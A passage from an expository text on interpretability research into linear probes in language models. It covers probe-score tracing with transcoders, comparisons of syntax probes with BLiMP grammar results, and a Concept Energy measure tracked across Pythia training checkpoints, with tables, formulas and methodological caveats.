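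The method would also work for a labelled probe. A researcher could insert "def" and "return" into an English letter and see whether a probe for Python code responds. If it does, the probe relies at least partly on the tokens themselves.

### Tracing a probe's score to its sources

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced probe scores back through Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced each MLP with a *transcoder*, a network that imitates the MLP using a small number of active components, and held the attention weights fixed. This let them calculate how much each component contributed to the probe's score for a single prompt. They then built a graph of the components that matter most and their connections, and another graph for the model's next-token prediction.

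Palit and colleagues trained a toxicity probe in Gemma on toxic sentences paired with polite versions of the same sentences, reasoning that the probe could not then rely on the topic. But a polite version usually replaces the offensive words, so those words are the most reliable difference between the classes. Two components in the first layer accounted for most of the probe's signal. One responded to insults about a person's intelligence and the other to strong swear words and slurs. The probe read the last token of the prompt, often at a much later layer, so its score largely reflected which words had appeared.

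The graphs showed similar shortcuts for other features. The probe for reasoning compared questions that require several facts with questions that require one. One component appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no single-fact prompts, but it responded to choices such as "formal or casual", so it detected the form of the question rather than reasoning. For sentiment, the most informative component was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detected film reviews in general.

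Palit and colleagues then removed groups of components and measured the effect on the probe and the model's output. The table gives the results for toxicity in Gemma.

| Components removed | Probe score | Prompts with a different next token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% |
| Only in the next-token graph | 101.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% |

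Removing the components found only in the probe's graph more than halved the probe's score but never changed the predicted token. Palit and colleagues conclude that separate circuits represent the concept and produce the output. This conclusion is too strong, because removing the shared components lowered the probe's score even more and also changed many predictions. The selection of components also made unchanged predictions more likely, since any component that contributed much to the predicted token would have appeared in the next-token graph and been excluded.

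The experiment also recorded only the most likely next token, so it could have missed changes in the probabilities of other tokens, or effects of toxicity information later in the answer. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the components found only in the probe's graph changed 25% of predictions. In Llama, removing such components had almost no effect on the probe score, so they did not explain the probe.

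### Comparing probe scores with grammatical behaviour

If models rely on the syntax that probes decode, we might expect models with more accurate syntax probes to do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this prediction in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear syntax probe, including the structural probe, on sentences from the Penn Treebank. The grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "donate" and "donates" after "The guests who conceal every waiter". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

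The researchers fitted a straight line to the 32 points,

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score},$$

and found no significant relationship for any of the three probes. When they divided BLiMP into 13 grammatical phenomena, only one was significantly related to probe scores. This was the agreement of words such as "himself" with the noun they refer to, and it held for two of the probes. A control probe that predicted similarity of word meaning instead of syntax fitted about as well, so the relationship may reflect the general quality of a model's activations.

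Agarwal and colleagues also compared results sentence by sentence for some difficult constructions. For subject-verb agreement, they checked whether the probe had linked the verb to its subject and whether the model had preferred the correct verb. The two results matched (both right or both wrong) for only 40–60% of the pairs. This is close to what unrelated results would give. If the probe is right with probability $p$ and the model with probability $q$, independently of each other, they match with probability

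$$pq + (1-p)(1-q),$$

which is 50% whenever $p = 0.5$, whatever the value of $q$.

The comparison between models is less conclusive. The 32 models' overall BLiMP accuracies fell within a range of about ten points, so a relationship would be hard to detect. The probes also reconstruct the whole grammatical tree, whereas each BLiMP pair depends on one detail. A model could represent that detail well but represent the rest of the tree badly or in a form these probes can't read. The study therefore shows that syntax probes are a poor substitute for testing grammar directly, but it does not rule out that models use the structure the probes find. A strong correlation would not have established use either, because better models might do better on both the probes and BLiMP.

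### Following the loss during training

Wang and colleagues compared how features developed during training with the directions that mattered most to the training loss. They used 19 checkpoints (saved copies) of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, from step 1 to step 143,000. The 12 features included parts of speech, grammatical relations, named entities and how common a word or sequence of words is.

At each layer and checkpoint, the weights of a linear probe define a set of $k$ perpendicular directions for the feature. These directions form the columns of a matrix $U$. For each token $i$ in a sample of text, the gradient $g_i$ measures how the next-token loss would respond to a small change in the activation. The share of the squared gradient that falls within the feature's directions is

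$$\pi = \frac{\sum_i \lVert U^\top g_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2}.$$

If the activation has $d$ entries, $k$ random directions would capture a share of $k/d$ on average. Wang and colleagues take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, then subtract the same quantity for a control probe trained on random word labels:

$$\text{Concept Energy} = \log_2 \frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{k_{\text{real}}/d} - \log_2 \frac{\pi_{\text{control}}}{k_{\text{control}}/d}.$$

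In Pythia-410M, activations have 1,024 entries and the part-of-speech probe has 15 directions, so random directions would capture about 1.5% of the squared gradient. Suppose the real probe's directions captured 11.7%, eight times the random share, and the control probe's captured 2.9%, twice the random share. Concept Energy would be $3 - 1 = 2$. When both probes have the same number of directions, Concept Energy equals $\log_2(\pi_{\text{real}}/\pi_{\text{control}})$.

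Wang and colleagues compared the timing of the first clear peak in Concept Energy with that of the steepest rise in selectivity, which is how much better the probe performs than its random-label control. They averaged the timings over layers and treated events less than half a checkpoint apart as simultaneous. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 features in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. Part of speech was an exception in both models, as its peak coincided with the steepest rise in Pythia-410M and came slightly after it in Pythia-1B.

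The order depends on how the researchers date the peak, as these counts show:

| Date used for Concept Energy | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so choosing the first peak favours an early date. The earliest checkpoints are also a problem, because the probe that defines a feature's directions doesn't work well before the feature becomes decodable, and the gradient along those directions may carry little information about the feature.

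Concept Energy comes closer to measuring use than a probe score does, because a large gradient means that a small change along the probe's directions would change the loss. But those directions may also encode correlated properties, as in amnesic probing, and the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Wang and colleagues warn against citing the measure as evidence that a model uses a concept.

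They also compared the timing of both events with changes in the model's behaviour. In Pythia-410M, they probed the last token before a verb for whether the verb would be singular or plural. Selectivity rose fastest around step 297 and Concept Energy peaked around step 357, too close together to tell which came first. Accuracy on BLiMP's agreement tests rose fastest around step 1,414, so the information was decodable well before the model's choices between sentences improved fastest.

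Word frequency showed the opposite pattern. The models' predictions were closest to overall word frequencies at step 256 in Pythia-410M and step 128 in Pythia-1B, then moved away from them, but token frequency remained highly decodable. The models may still have used it alongside other information, but the probe's steady score did not reflect the change in their predictions.

### Word categories and the output matrix

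Information can also be decodable before the model can express it, because training has to shape the output (unembedding) matrix as well as the activations. *Learning to Read Out* tracked the rows of this matrix through the training of several Pythia models. For each of 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, it trained a linear probe to recognise the category's tokens from their rows. A token has the same row in every context, so these categories are context-free features.

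In Pythia-160M, the median balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on positives and negatives) rose from 0.50 at the start of training to 0.87 at the end. For 33 of the 35 categories, the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000. The study used three controls. It shuffled labels among tokens with similar frequency, length and spacing, trained probes on such properties alone, and trained probes to recognise random sets of tokens that matched a category on them. The properties alone predicted some categories well early in training, but from step 512 the row probes had higher median accuracy. By step 1,000, accuracy for all 35 categories also exceeded the 95th percentile of both randomised controls (shuffled labels and random sets). Keeping variants such as "dog" and "Dog" in the same split lowered the final median only to 0.84. The rows had therefore acquired information about meaning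 that the matched properties could not explain, but these probes do not measure how far the model relies on the categories.

The activations developed earlier than the output matrix. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe identified the subject's number almost perfectly by step 512, while the model still chose between the verbs at chance. Using the output matrix from any other intermediate checkpoint did not improve the choice. The activations encoded number along a direction that did not yet separate the scores of the two verbs.

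At step 512, the model's answers alone would therefore suggest that it had not represented the subject's number, while a probe alone would suggest that it could already choose the verb. A similar delay may explain part of the gap between decodability and grammatical behaviour in Pythia-410M. *Learning to Read Out* examined three Pythia models and found that the output matrix changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600. The largest improvement in behaviour that Wang and colleagues measured falls within this period.

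To test whether the output matrix causes such delays, *Learning to Read Out* trained small models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast this matrix learned. It compared how well a probe could decode how common the next token was with how well the model's output reflected it. Early in training, the gap between the two was smaller when the matrix learned faster. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal and fast settings and by step 2,048 at the slow one, although all the models reached nearly the same final loss. The study trained only one model at each setting. The effect may also be smaller in larger models, because the output matrix holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.
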